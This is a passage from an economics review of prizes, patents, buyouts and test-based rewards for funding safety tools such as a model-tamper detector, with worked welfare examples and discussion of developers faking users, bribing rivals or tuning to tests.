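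Many real prizes do not involve free release. Brennan and colleagues list the terms of 21 prizes. Only four required the winner to transfer its intellectual property, 14 required a licence, and three required neither. Most of these sponsors seem to have cared more about getting a particular problem solved than about making the solution free to everybody, so their choices are little guide to how a funder should weigh deadweight loss.

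### The best flat prize

In Shavell and van Ypersele's model, a developer decides how much to spend on research. More spending makes success more likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The developer knows how much demand there would be for the tool, while the government knows only how likely each level of demand is.

The developer spends on research until the last dollar raises its expected reward by one dollar. It would spend the ideal amount if the reward were the tool's full value. Under an exclusive right, the reward is profit, which is less than the full value, so the developer spends too little. It still spends more on tools that are more valuable.

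A developer that expects a flat prize spends the same amount whatever the tool is worth. Shavell and van Ypersele show that the best flat prize equals the tool's expected value. This prize makes developers spend too much on tools worth less than average and too little on tools worth more. The government can set it without knowing how spending affects the chance of success, but needs that information to tell whether the prize is better than a patent.

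In their numerical example, a developer who spends *k* succeeds with probability 1 − *e*^(−0.1*k*). The table below applies this formula to a detector that is equally likely to be worth 50 or 150, with linear demand and no cost of raising funds.

| | Spending if worth 50 | Spending if worth 150 | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 16 | 27 | 68 |
| Exclusive right | 9 | 20 | 45 |
| Flat prize of 100 | 23 | 23 | 67 |

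The flat prize comes close to the ideal even though it gets both spending levels wrong. With this formula, moderate spending makes success likely, so errors in spending do little harm and avoiding deadweight loss matters more. Shavell and van Ypersele prove that the prize must do better than exclusive rights if research is cheap enough or if the government's estimate of value is accurate enough.

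In their own example, whether the prize or the patent does better depends on how they distribute the values. When values cluster around the middle, welfare is 321.57 with the prize and 321.51 with the patent. When demand is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, welfare is 332.84 with the prize and 334.04 with the patent. The gaps are tiny partly because they chose a demand curve that gives a deadweight loss of only 0.51, compared with an average value of 368. The example proves that either system can produce higher welfare, but it can't be used to estimate how much the choice matters.

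### How widely values have to vary

A simpler case gives an exact rule. Suppose raising money costs nothing extra, demand is linear, and the development cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *C*, where *C* is higher than any reward on offer. The developer either builds the tool or doesn't, and the development cost is unrelated to the tool's value.

With a flat prize *R*, the developer builds with probability *R/C*, at an average cost of *R*/2. Expected welfare is therefore (*R/C*) × (mean value − *R*/2). This is highest when *R* equals the mean value, which gives

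*(mean of v)² / 2C*.

With an exclusive right, the developer of a tool worth *v* earns *v*/2 and builds with probability *v*/2*C*. The tool brings society 3*v*/4 after the deadweight loss and costs *v*/4 to build on average, so the net gain is *v*/2 when the developer builds. Expected welfare is

*(mean of v²) / 4C*.

The mean of *v²* equals the square of the mean of *v* plus the square of its standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their mean. The exclusive right therefore does better only if the standard deviation of *v* exceeds its mean.

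Suppose that costs run from 0 to 1,000, one tool in ten is worth 820, and the rest are worth 20. The mean value is 100 and the standard deviation is 240, so exclusive rights should easily outperform a prize. The best flat prize is 100, which leads developers to build a tenth of each kind of tool. The valuable tools add 7.7 to expected welfare and the others subtract 2.7, for a total of 5. With exclusive rights, developers build 41 percent of the valuable tools and only 1 percent of the others, and expected welfare is 16.9.

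That is still half of the 33.8 a funder could achieve if it knew each tool's value and paid exactly that amount. An exclusive right achieves half of the ideal for every tool in this setting, because developers build too rarely and then turn away users.

The condition holds only if values are very uneven. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 200, the standard deviation is only 58 percent of the mean, and the flat prize does better. A common model for skewed quantities is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Under this model, exclusive rights do better if a tool one standard deviation above the median on that curve is worth more than about 2.3 times the median tool. Safety tools could plausibly vary that much, since one method might become standard practice while most others find no users.

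Assuming that money for the prize costs nothing to raise also favours the prize. At *λ* = 0.3, exclusive rights do better once the standard deviation of value exceeds only half the mean. At *λ* = 0.5, the two systems tie under linear demand if every tool has the same value, so any variation in value makes exclusive rights better.

However, the rule assumes that profit always rises with value, which may not hold if much of a tool's value lies in what other people build on it. Shavell and van Ypersele give the example of James Watt, who refused to license improvements to his steam engine. Jonathan Hornblower and Richard Trevithick had to wait for his patent to expire in 1800 before they could develop their high-pressure engine. If Watt had received a reward instead of a patent, they could have started at once, although a government would also have found it hard to estimate what those later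 improvements were worth.

### Letting the developer choose

A funder can offer a reward and let the developer choose between it and an exclusive right. Developers will keep the right if their tool is valuable enough and take the reward otherwise. Shavell and van Ypersele prove that, in their model, this optional reward always does better than exclusive rights alone, however little the government knows.

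Their proof starts with a reward equal to the value of the least valuable tool that anyone might develop. A developer takes it only if it is more than the profit from an exclusive right. Three things follow:

- Everyone can use the tool free, so the deadweight loss disappears.
- The developer does more research, because the reward is higher than the profit would have been.
- The extra research is worthwhile, because the reward is no higher than the value of any tool.

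Developers that keep the right behave as before, so some outcomes improve and none gets worse. When values vary continuously, the best optional reward is higher still. Raising the reward slightly attracts developers that were almost indifferent between it and the right. Their research hardly changes, because the reward and the right pay almost the same, but the deadweight loss on their tools disappears. In Shavell and van Ypersele's example, the least valuable innovation is worth 45 and the best optional reward is 327.

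The table compares several schemes when costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 and there is no cost of funds. The second column of figures has a smaller spread of values.

| | One tool in ten worth 820, the rest 20 | One tool in ten worth 300, the rest 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value | 100 | 120 |
| Standard deviation | 240 | 60 |
| Welfare with a compulsory flat prize | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| Welfare with an exclusive right | 16.9 | 4.5 |
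| Welfare with an optional reward | 17.0 | 6.75 |
| Welfare with an exclusive right plus a flat bonus | 17.2 | 4.95 |
| Welfare if the funder sees each value | 33.8 | 9.0 |

When most of the value comes from a few tools, the optional reward adds very little. A reward of 20 doubles the number of minor tools that get built, but the developers of major tools ignore it. The improvement is certain under the model's assumptions, but it may be too small to cover the cost of administering the reward.

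The proof also requires every tool to have some value. Shavell and van Ypersele justify this by assuming that the government can screen out worthless innovations. But suppose that half of the minor tools are useless and still pass the funder's test. A reward of 20 is then worse than exclusive rights alone. The funder's best offer is 10, at which the gain on useful tools exactly offsets the waste on useless ones. If more than half of the minor tools are useless, every optional reward does harm. The result therefore holds however little the government knows about demand, provided it can identify worthless tools.

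Costly public money also weakens the case for an optional reward. With *λ* at 0.3 and no useless tools, the best optional reward is 12.5 and raises welfare by only about 0.02, compared with 0.09 when public money is free.

A compulsory reward can do better than an optional one when values are fairly similar. In the second column of the table, a reward of 100 attracts the ordinary developers, but a developer with a tool worth 300 keeps its exclusive right, which would earn it 150. That developer then charges users, causing a deadweight loss of 75. Raising the reward to 150 would persuade it to accept, but the others would then build tools that cost more than they are worth. A compulsory reward of 120 avoids the monopoly price and overpays less than a reward of 150 would. Such a rule is hard to enforce for software, because a developer refused a patent can still keep its code secret and charge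 for access.

The bonus in the table comes from another scheme that Shavell and van Ypersele suggest, in which every developer keeps its exclusive right and also receives cash. The best bonus equals the average gain that paying users keep, which is 25 in the first column and 30 in the second. The bonus offsets some of the underinvestment but leaves the monopoly price in place.

An optional reward has political advantages too. Companies have no reason to oppose it, because it can only raise their profits. It also limits the harm a stingy government can do, since a developer can turn down a poor offer.

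### Hidden market size and hidden quality

Weyl and Tirole look for something between a prize and a full exclusive right. They begin by noting that paying developers by the number of people who use a free product doesn't account for how much each user would have been willing to pay. In the 1990s, the web browser Netscape Navigator had a huge number of users but sold at a low price, because it offered little that rival browsers lacked. Customers of the online service AOL paid much more, but there were fewer of them, so a payment per user would have favoured Navigator.

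The model has three hidden numbers. Market size, *σ*, is the number of people who would use the tool if it were free. Quality, *m*, is the price a monopolist would charge for it. The development cost is *c*. Demand at price *p* is *q = σQ(p/m)*, so every tool's demand curve has the same shape, stretched sideways by *σ* and upwards by *m*. With linear demand, the tool's value is *σm*. The original detector has 10,000 potential users and a monopoly price of $10, so it is worth $100,000.

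The funder cannot see any of the three numbers, but it later observes the price *p* and the quantity *q*. It pays the developer

*t(q^(1−α) p^α)*,

where *t* is a schedule that never falls as the quantity in brackets rises. (If it did fall, a developer could earn more by turning customers away.) The number *α* sets how much weight price gets. At *α* = 0, the funder pays by quantity alone. At *α* = 1/2, the payment depends on *pq*, which is revenue, so the developer charges the full monopoly price.

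For any *α* in between, the developer chooses the price that maximizes *q^(1−α) p^α*. Every developer then charges the same fraction of its monopoly price, whatever the size of its market or the quality of its tool. With linear demand, that fraction is 2*α*. At *α* = 0.25, the detector sells for $5, and the deadweight loss is 6.25 percent of its value, compared with 25 percent at the monopoly price. The funder doesn't need to know each tool's monopoly price, as it would to cap prices at half that level, because developers choose the price themselves.

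The drawback is that the payment no longer tracks value exactly. Value depends equally on market size and quality, but the payment depends on *σ^(1−α) m^α*, which gives market size more weight whenever *α* is below 1/2.

Suppose one tool has 100,000 potential users and a monopoly price of 20 cents, so it is worth 20 (in thousands of dollars). A specialist tool has 1,000 potential users and a monopoly price of $820, so it is worth 820. If the funder paid by quantity, the first tool would earn at least as much as the specialist tool. The specialist tool can earn more once *α* rises above about 0.36. At that point, developers charge about 72 percent of the monopoly price and the deadweight loss is 13 percent of value. If these were the only two kinds of tool, the funder would not need to raise *α* further, because it could pay each kind what it is worth after the deadweight loss. With one specialist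 tool in ten, as before, and free funds, expected welfare would be about 25.6, compared with 19.0 under full monopoly pricing with the best cash top-up.

Real tools vary in many more ways, so no single *α* separates all the good ones from the bad. Under Weyl and Tirole's best payment schedule, the payment at each level of *q^(1−α) p^α* equals the average value of the tools whose developers are only just willing to build at that payment. This is Shavell and van Ypersele's rule for a flat prize, applied separately at each level.

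They then show that the best *α* normally lies between 0 and 1/2:

- Near 0, a small increase does almost no harm to users. With linear demand, the deadweight loss is *α*² times the tool's value, so it is only 0.25 percent at *α* = 0.05. But the increase starts to favour tools that people value highly.
- Near 1/2, the payment already ranks tools almost correctly, so a further increase improves the choice of projects very little. The deadweight loss keeps rising.
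- Above 1/2, developers charge more than the monopoly price and the funder gives too much weight to quality, so both problems get worse.

The result that *α* should be above 0 needs an extra condition, which Weyl and Tirole call "no shooting in the dark". This condition holds if every flat prize would do more harm than good by attracting too many worthless projects. Full market power is never best in their model, even without this condition.

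The best *α* depends on two features of the available projects. One is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of tools rises when the reward goes up by 1 percent. A higher price harms users of every tool, including tools that developers would have built anyway. That harm is worth accepting only if a slightly larger reward would persuade many more developers to build.

The other is inequality, measured by the variance of the logarithm of *m/σ*, the ratio of a tool's quality to its market size. If all tools had the same ratio, quantity alone would rank them correctly. The funder can estimate this variance from market data because price divided by quantity is proportional to *m/σ*.

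When the product of the two is large, Weyl and Tirole's approximation for linear demand reduces to

*α ≈ 1/2 − 1/(3V)*,

where *V* is the average of that product, weighted towards the most profitable tools. An *α* of 0.45 therefore requires *V* to be about 6.7. If costs are spread evenly from zero, the elasticity is 1, and the variance itself has to be about 6.7. A tool one standard deviation above the middle would then have a ratio of price to quantity 13 times that of the middle tool. Pricing near the monopoly level is therefore best only if tools differ enormously or supply responds strongly to rewards.

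Weyl and Tirole also use 0.45 in a made-up example of how a government might apply the scheme. A study committee estimates that a product's social value is about 1.5*p^0.81 for each unit sold at price p. A developer that charges $5 then receives about $5.50 per copy, and one that charges $20 receives about $17, so the government in effect subsidises the cheap product and taxes the expensive one. This discourages high prices but still pays developers more for products that people value more.

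They suggest that medicines need less market power than software, because clinical trials can show how much good a medicine does, while engineers often misjudge what people will pay for a program. A tamper detector probably falls between the two, because a test can measure how many tampered models the detector catches, but not how much hospitals care about catching them.

The model treats government transfers as free, so a positive *λ* would strengthen the case for charging users. It also depends on accurate figures for price and quantity. Weyl and Tirole reply that tax authorities already collect such figures, but a developer with a large payment at stake might arrange fake purchases. In the model in *Prizes and Patents Using Market Signals to Provide Incentives for Innovations*, well-designed prizes achieve the efficient amount of innovation without deadweight loss if innovators can't manipulate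 market signals. Patents are necessary if innovators can manipulate those signals through bribes or by buying back their own products.

Spulber (2014), in *Prices versus Prizes*, defends markets more strongly. He considers the deadweight-loss argument for prizes flawed and argues that prices in the market for inventions provide signals to guide invention as conditions change. Weyl and Tirole's scheme keeps some of that signal because developers still have to find customers willing to pay.

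### Renewal fees as a menu

Selling exclusive rights of different lengths also makes use of the developer's knowledge. The length a developer buys can reveal whether its tool is valuable, though not whether the tool was expensive to develop. Suppose one detector earns 40 a year and another earns 4. If an extra year of protection costs 10, only the first detector's developer will buy it.

Most patent systems already charge fees of this kind, which owners must keep paying to hold a patent in force. Cornelli and Schankerman (1999), in *Patent renewals and R&D incentives*, report that owners typically let more than half of all patents lapse within ten years of applying. Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Optimality of the Patent Renewal System*, proves that when costs and benefits are hidden, a renewal scheme, possibly with subsidies, can achieve whatever a government could achieve by asking developers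 for their information and rewarding them according to their answers. Under plausible conditions, however, the best scheme gives every patent the same length.

Cornelli and Schankerman find more reason to vary patent length, because in their model firms also decide how much research to do. Some firms are better at research, but the government can't tell which. A single patent length gives the weaker firms too much incentive and the stronger firms too little. A menu of lengths and fees lets the stronger firms buy longer protection, which encourages them to do more research. The fees have to rise steeply enough that weaker firms prefer shorter patents. The government can choose the best menu without knowing how research ability is distributed among firms, but it needs that information to choose the best single length.

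Yearly renewal has an advantage over paying the whole fee at the start if owners learn what their invention is worth only after they patent it. Suppose a tool is equally likely to earn nothing or 20 a year. Its owner can pay for a short period, find out which it is, and then drop the patent or extend it. Cornelli and Schankerman cite studies that found owners do most of this learning within four or five years.

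They simulate the best menu using a distribution of research ability based on profits and research spending in US manufacturing. The best single patent length is between 15 and 19 years. Under the menu, even the smallest inventions get about 7 years, most get between 8 and 15, and the few most valuable ones get much more than the usual 20. The menu raises welfare by 2 to 7 percent compared with the best single length, and by more than 10 percent for some parameter values.

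In the best menu, fees take a larger share of profit from patents that last longer, but actual fees do not follow this pattern. Cornelli and Schankerman estimate that in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, fees took about half of the profit from patents that owners dropped early and less than 1 percent from those they kept for the full legal term. Governments set these fees to fund patent offices, so the existing system is weak evidence that renewal fees sort inventions well.

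A menu would not help in the linear-demand example. Cornelli and Schankerman show that one length is best for everyone if profit rises in proportion to research spending, and users' gains and deadweight loss are fixed shares of profit. With the detector's shares, their formula gives permanent protection. Varying the length helps when larger inventions bring society more benefit per dollar of profit. This may be true of some breakthroughs, but Cornelli and Schankerman call the evidence unresolved.

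Weyl and Tirole object more broadly that earlier models in this literature either forbid government payments to the developer or assume that the government knows so little that prizes can only drain its funds. Such models can show how to divide up exclusive rights, but not whether to use them.

The criticism fits Cornelli and Schankerman fairly well. They choose to study a government that uses patents, and mention only in passing that the best fee for a weak firm could be negative, making it a subsidy. The government would then have to check that the firm really innovated. The criticism fits Scotchmer less well, because her schemes can include subsidies. Shavell and van Ypersele note that a later version of her paper works out some renewal schemes that also pay rewards.

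## Rewards tied to sales, use or test results

A funder that waits until people are using the tool can measure its value, or something close to it, and base the prize on that instead of guessing in advance. Chari, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2010) show in *Prizes and Patents* that if the measurement is accurate, a prize equal to the measured value produces the efficient amount of innovation even when the cost is hidden, just as a prize of *v* does when the funder knows the value from the start. In the earlier example, where one tool in ten was worth 820 and the rest 20, this prize yields the full expected welfare of 33.8, compared with 16.9 under exclusive rights.

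The measurement can be noisy, provided the errors average out and the developer doesn't mind risk. If the funder is equally likely to measure a detector worth 100 at 70 or at 130, a developer paid the measured value still expects 100. When raising money is costly, the funder should pay less than the measured value. With *λ* at 0.3 and development costs spread evenly from zero, the earlier formula for the best prize gives 62.5 percent of the measured value.

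Chari and colleagues suggest two ways for the funder to learn about a tool's value. The funder could publish the tool, let any firm supply it and count the sales. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of a copy, so total sales show how large the market is. Alternatively, the funder could ask both the developer and a rival firm that has seen the tool what it is worth, and pay the developer only if their reports agree. The rival gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth, so Chari and colleagues add a second round for cases where the reports differ. The developer then chooses between two rewards, designed so that its choice reveals whose report was true. The rival earns a bonus if it was right and pays a penalty if it was wrong.

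### Kremer's patent buyout

In Kremer's scheme, the funder learns a patent's value from an auction. A developer that wants to sell its patent requests an auction and pays the administrative costs. Rival firms submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder would pay the second-highest bid. A firm's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it does best to bid what it thinks the patent is worth.

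The funder uses the bids to estimate the patent's private value, multiplies the estimate by a fixed markup and offers that amount to the developer, which can refuse and keep the patent. If the developer accepts, a lottery determines whether the funder releases the tool free, which is the usual outcome, or sells the patent to the highest bidder. The occasional sales are needed because firms that never had to pay would have no reason to bid carefully.

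With linear demand, a patent on the detector is worth 50 to its owner, and the detector is worth 100 to society. A funder that pays twice the patent's value to its owner gives the developer the full 100. If the funder sells one patent in twenty, the average deadweight loss falls from 25 to 1.25.

Kremer treats 2 as a conservative markup. He cites estimates that research's social return is at least twice its private return. Free release would raise the social return by another quarter, because it removes the deadweight loss. He also guesses that a quarter of research money is spent duplicating existing products, which makes original research worth a third more than the average. Multiplying these factors gives a markup of 3.33.

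He suggests basing the offer on the third-highest bid, so that one or two unusually high bids can't distort it. Suppose that bid is 36. If the top bid is typically 1.25 times the third, and the private value is typically 1.1 times the top bid, the funder estimates the private value at 49.5 and offers twice that, 99.

Bidders usually know less than the developer about a patent's value, which can stop an auction from working. Suppose they know only that the patent is worth between 20 and 80. Without a markup, the developer would accept only offers above the patent's true value, so a winner that bid more than 20 would overpay on average. Bids would fall to 20, and the developer wouldn't sell. With a markup of 2, bidders bid 50 under Kremer's formula. The funder offers twice that, 100, and every developer accepts.

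Kremer warns that the problem may persist if values are skewed. In this example, the developers of a patent worth 20 and a patent worth 80 both get 100, because the funder can learn from the auction only what the bidders know.

Kremer thinks buyouts suit medicines best. Rivals can judge how well a drug works from the trials required for approval, other firms can usually make it cheaply, and it needs little further development. Bidders for a tamper detector would need public test results, and the tool needs regular updates. A developer that expects a buyout has a strong reason to improve the tool beforehand, since at a markup of 2 it receives a dollar for each extra 50 cents of private value. It has much less reason to improve the tool after the sale. To address this, Kremer suggests either leaving the patent in private hands for the first seven years or selling a few licences instead of releasing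 the tool to everyone.

Buyouts also affect competing tools. Firms would bid less for one detector if they expected the funder to release a rival for free the next year. Kremer would let the owner of the older patent auction it again alongside the new one. A single lottery draw would then determine whether the funder releases both or sells each to its highest bidder.

Perhaps the chief weakness, in Kremer's view, is that developers could bribe bidders. Suppose a developer persuades three rivals to bid 150 each for a patent worth 50, enough to control the third-highest bid. The funder's estimate triples, and the developer gets about 300 instead of 100. Occasional sales give independent bidders a reason to bid honestly, but they can't stop this collusion. The winner risks paying 150 for something worth 50, but if the funder sells only one patent in twenty, the winner's expected loss is 5. Even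 if the funder sold half of them, the expected loss would be only 50, which the developer could easily cover.

### Paying for each user

A simpler scheme is to release the tool free and pay the developer for each user. If the funder pays $10 for each of the 10,000 organisations that use the detector, the developer receives $100,000, which equals the tool's value. The funder only has to set the rate and count the users accurately.

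The rate is hard to set because a count of users doesn't show how much each would have paid, as the comparison of Netscape with AOL showed. *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* (Galasso, Mitchell and Virag, 2014) makes the same point about sales in a competitive market. Paying per scan would be worse, because the developer could set the program to scan every model once an hour.

Robert Guell and Marvin Fischbaum proposed selling a new drug in a small test market for a short time. The government would use the sales to estimate the drug's value in the whole market and pay that amount as a prize. Chari and colleagues object that the developer would have a strong incentive to inflate demand in the test market. If the test covered a hundredth of the market, each false sale would add a hundred sales to the estimate.

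### The advance market commitment

An advance market commitment also pays for each unit, but the funder makes the promise before development and pays only when a buyer chooses the product. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) gives the first formal analysis. The funder chooses the size of the fund and the subsidy per unit. For example, it could put $60,000 in escrow and pay the developer $12 for each of the first 5,000 organisations that adopt the detector at a price of $1. Once the fund runs out, the developer has to keep selling at a low price agreed in advance. Galasso and colleagues cite a similar proposal for a malaria vaccine, in which donors would pay $14 for each of the first 200 million treatments sold at $1, or $2.8 billion in total.

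The commitment is meant to prevent hold-up, described earlier, in which a funder cuts its offer once the developer has paid for the work. Putting the money in escrow protects the developer only if the funder can't use it for anything else. Kremer and colleagues find that if the funder can, the basic commitment gives the developer no incentive to invest.

The $1 from each organisation acts as a "kill switch". If a detector meets every technical condition in the contract but is useless to hospitals, they won't pay even $1 for it, and the funder pays nothing. This protection matters most when the product is years away, because nobody can write a complete specification that early.

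Promising the subsidy early can also reduce the developer's information rent, because before development has gone far, the developer may not know its production costs much better than the funder does. But the subsidy has to be larger, since it must pay for research as well as production.

When the research is nearly finished, the main aim is to get the supplier to build enough capacity. Kremer and colleagues find that the basic design has no effect on capacity when there is a single supplier and the fund earns interest, because the supplier will eventually collect the whole fund anyway and the interest makes up for the wait. A better design divides the fund according to how much each supplier commits to provide, as donors did in the pneumococcal vaccine pilot launched in 2009. Capacity matters for a detector that runs on the developer's servers but hardly matters for one that hospitals download.

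Chari and colleagues warn that suppliers could cheat by secretly buying their own vaccine. Suppliers could also offer countries discounts on other products, such as antibiotics, in return for larger vaccine orders. A cloud company could similarly offer cheaper hosting to customers that adopt its detector. If the $1 charge goes to the developer, it doesn't prevent false purchases, because the developer would be paying itself. If the charge went to the funder instead, each false purchase would cost the developer at least $1.

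### An exclusive right that ends with a payment

Galasso and colleagues propose watching how sales respond to price. The developer starts with an exclusive right, and the funder records prices and quantities sold. As the funder learns about demand, it moves the price towards the cost of a copy. Eventually it ends the right and pays the developer a sum based on the tool's estimated value. The developer then earns as much as if it had charged each user the most they would pay.

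If the detector is released free, the funder learns only one point on the demand curve, 10,000 users at a price of zero. Charging $1 for a while would reveal a second point. If 500 organisations stop using the detector at that price and demand is linear, the last user would leave at $20, so the detector is worth 100. If 5,000 leave, the last would leave at $2, and the detector is worth only 10. The experiment does little harm, because even if the $1 price lasted for the tool's whole life and drove away 500 organisations, the deadweight loss would be only 0.25.

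However, the estimate depends on the shape of the demand curve. Four specialist users who would each pay $20,000 would add $80,000 to the detector's value, but a price of $1 wouldn't reveal them. Galasso and colleagues show that when the developer can't manipulate the results, the funder can get as close as it likes to the ideal outcome for a large set of demand curves, including those economists typically use.

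They also consider developers that misreport their prices. Their example is a 2001 settlement in which Merck, Schering and Warrick agreed to pay $4.2 million after Wisconsin accused them of manipulating wholesale prices to increase payments from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme.

If the funder can still vary the price after the buyout, false reports made beforehand don't matter, because the funder will learn the true demand later and can punish a developer that lied. If the funder can't vary the price later but lying is expensive, it can insist on a series of results that would cost too much to fake. The buyout then gives developers the same incentive to do research as a patent and leaves society better off. Even if lying costs nothing, under the best scheme the developer sells more than a monopolist with an ordinary patent would, and the funder pays part of the reward in cash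 near the end.

These results are more favorable to cash payments than those of Chari and colleagues, and they don't require rivals who know what the tool is worth. But they require a funder that keeps its promises for years and always knows how many units the developer has sold. That is plausible for medicines but less so for software, because copies are free and anyone can open an account.

### False users and bribed rivals

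Suppose the funder pays $10 for each organisation that uses the detector, and the developer can set up a fake organisation for $1.20. A developer with 10,000 real users could add 5,000 fake ones for $6,000 and collect another $50,000. The developer might even make more money without a working tool. Building the detector costs $30,000 and brings in $100,000 from 10,000 real users, for a profit of $70,000. Faking all 10,000 users costs only $12,000, which raises the profit to $88,000.

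Chari and colleagues work out when this kind of cheating makes exclusive rights necessary. In this part of their model, the funder knows the cost of development but can't tell whether the developer has done the work. The developer can make its tool look better than it is, at a cost proportional to the exaggeration.

A prize that pays for development must be at least as large as the development cost. If faking the highest quality costs less than development, developers with worthless tools will fake it and take the prize. In that case, any scheme that leads to innovation must include some exclusive right, because such a right is worth nothing to a developer with a worthless tool. A prize alone is enough if faking the lowest quality worth developing costs at least as much as real development.

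They also solve an example with only one kind of worthwhile tool, in which faking is possible but not free. The best prize equals the cost of faking, and an exclusive right earns the developer the rest of the reward. For the detector, this means a prize of $12,000 and an exclusive right for 36 percent of the tool's life, which earns the remaining $18,000. The deadweight loss is $9,000. If faking were free, the exclusive right would have to earn the full $30,000, and the deadweight loss would be $15,000. If faking cost $30,000, the funder could pay the whole reward in cash with no deadweight loss.

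Spending money to make cheating expensive can therefore be worthwhile. Suppose the funder audits one user in ten, refuses to pay for any fake it finds and fines the developer $100 for each. A fake user now brings in $9 on average, but costs $1.20 to set up and $10 in expected fines.

Bribes cause a similar problem when the funder relies on rivals for information. Chari and colleagues find that if developers can secretly pay rivals unlimited bribes, the rivals' reports are useless. The funder then does best by offering no prizes and giving every tool a patent of the same length.

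They call this result "very strong, perhaps overly strong", because it implies that research subsidies don't work either, and some have. If a developer can pay rivals only a limited amount, the funder can offer them more to expose a false claim. For example, a rival that could get at most 20 from the developer would report honestly for 25. Firms that trade favours over many years can also offer each other only a limited amount, so their collusion doesn't by itself justify patents.

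### Prizes for passing a test

Some safety tools will have few buyers, so a funder may prefer to base the prize on a test. Suppose it publishes the 200 models it will use to test detectors. A developer could write a program that recognises those 200 and fails on all others. If this program costs 5 and a real detector costs 30, any prize large enough to cover the real detector more than covers the fake one.

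Keeping the test models secret makes this kind of tuning much harder, but a developer that can enter repeatedly and see each score can still learn which changes raise it. The funder therefore has to limit the number of attempts or use new models each time.

Keeping the test secret doesn't stop a bad tool from passing by luck. Suppose the test has 20 models, and a detector passes if it classifies at least 15 correctly. A program that guesses at random passes about 2 percent of the time. A developer that enters 50 such programs has a 65 percent chance that at least one will pass. With 100 models and a pass mark of 75, each program's chance of passing falls below one in a million.

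Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*, model a technology firm where an engineer knows more than the firm about a proposed feature and decides whether to run a costly trial. The firm launches the feature if the results are good enough, but harmful features sometimes pass by chance. It can pay the engineer a fixed bonus for each launch and a share of the feature's long-run value. If the feature turns out to be harmful, the engineer must share the loss, up to a limit.

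For a safety tool, the bonus is like a prize for passing a test, and the share is like a later payment that depends on how well the tool works in practice. The limit on the engineer's losses is like a limit on clawback, the funder's recovery of money already paid.

A simplified example shows why this limit matters. Testing a detector costs the developer 4 and the funder 6. The developer knows that its detector has a 20 percent chance of being good, in which case it is worth 60. Otherwise it is bad and would cause users losses of 50, because they would trust models that someone had tampered with. Good detectors always pass the test, and bad ones pass 10 percent of the time. On average, the test leads to gains of 12 and losses of 4. The net gain of 8 is less than the total testing cost of 10, so the test isn't worth running.

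A developer that received 40 percent of the gains and bore 40 percent of the losses would expect 3.2 from a test that costs it 4, so it wouldn't enter. If the funder can't recover any money from the developer, the developer keeps its share of the gains but bears none of the losses, so it expects 4.8 and enters. To prevent the developer from entering, the funder has to be able to recover at least 10 when a bad detector passes.

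A small fixed prize solves the problem without a clawback. With a prize of 13, the developer enters only if its detector has at least a 23 percent chance of being good, the lowest chance at which testing is worthwhile. If the prize is above 40, even a developer that knows its detector is bad will enter.

Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They judge a contract by the share of the best possible profit that it guarantees, whatever the engineer privately knows. In their main model, a feature has either a value that both sides know or an alternative value that only the engineer knows. If the known value is zero, a launch bonus alone is best. If it is high enough, the best contract depends on how much loss the firm can pass on to the engineer. If the firm can pass on a large loss, sharing the long-run value is enough. If it can pass on only a moderate loss, it has to add a bonus. If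 it can pass on very little, no contract guarantees it any profit.

They also consider a firm that knows much less about what its engineers might propose. In that case, no contract of this type guarantees the firm a positive share of the profit from every worthwhile trial. If the firm cares only about trials with large expected gains, the best contracts always combine a bonus with a share of long-run value.

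The model only partly fits safety tools, because it assumes that a bad feature costs as much to develop and test as a good one. A prize for a new detector has to cover development costs that a developer with a worthless entry avoids. In the example, a developer that spends 30 on a detector that is sure to work needs a prize of at least 34. But the funder doesn't know the development cost and might offer 60 to attract developers whose costs are higher. A worthless entry would then earn 6 on average and cost 4. To keep such entries out, the funder would have to reduce their chance of passing from 10 percent to below about 6.7 percent, or change when it pays.

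| Defence | Tuning to the test | Passing by chance | False users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld test | Makes it much harder | Helps only if the test is long and attempts are few | No help |
| Delayed payment based on performance | Helps, because tuned tools fail on new models | Helps, because lucky tools fail in use | No help if the funder measures performance by counting users |
| Clawback | Helps if the failure comes to light | Helps if the failure comes to light | Helps if audits find the fakes |

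Clawback works only if the developer still has the money, and a small safety group may already have spent it on salaries. The funder could instead hold back part of the prize, for example by paying 36 when the detector passes and 24 after a year of satisfactory use. A worthless entry that passes 10 percent of the time and then fails in use would earn 3.6 on average, less than the 4 it costs to enter. The developer of a good detector would still get 60, though it might have to borrow to cover its costs until the second payment. It would also need protection in case the funder refuses to pay the rest once it has the tool. The funder could provide this by putting the 24 in escrow and letting an independent tester decide when to release it.

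## Several possible developers: auctions, contests and duplicated work

Suppose that two teams could build the tamper detector. Each knows its own cost but not the other's, and the funder knows neither. Both costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and one tells nothing about the other. The detector is worth 100, and a second one would add nothing. (Amounts are still hypothetical and in thousands of dollars.)

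A funder that deals with one developer has to pay it a large information rent or risk losing the tool. With two teams, the funder can use each team's offer to limit what it pays the other. But if both teams do the work before anyone knows who will win, society pays for the same tool twice.

### Auctioning the contract

In a second-price procurement auction, each team names the lowest payment it would accept for building the detector. The lower bidder wins the contract, and the funder pays it the amount of the higher bid on delivery. As in Kremer's patent auction, each bidder does best by bidding its true cost. If a team with a cost of 40 bid 50, it could lose the job to a rival that bid 45 and miss a profit of 5. If it bid 30 and the rival bid 35, it would win the job but be paid 5 less than its cost.

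On average, the lower of the two costs is 33.3 and the higher is 66.7. The funder therefore pays an average of 66.7, of which the cheaper team spends 33.3 and keeps 33.3. With only one developer, a prize of 100 gets the tool built at an average cost of 50 and leaves the developer an average rent of 50. If public money costs nothing extra to raise, adding the second team increases society's average net gain from 50 to 66.7. With ten teams, the winner would spend 9.1 on average and be paid 18.2.

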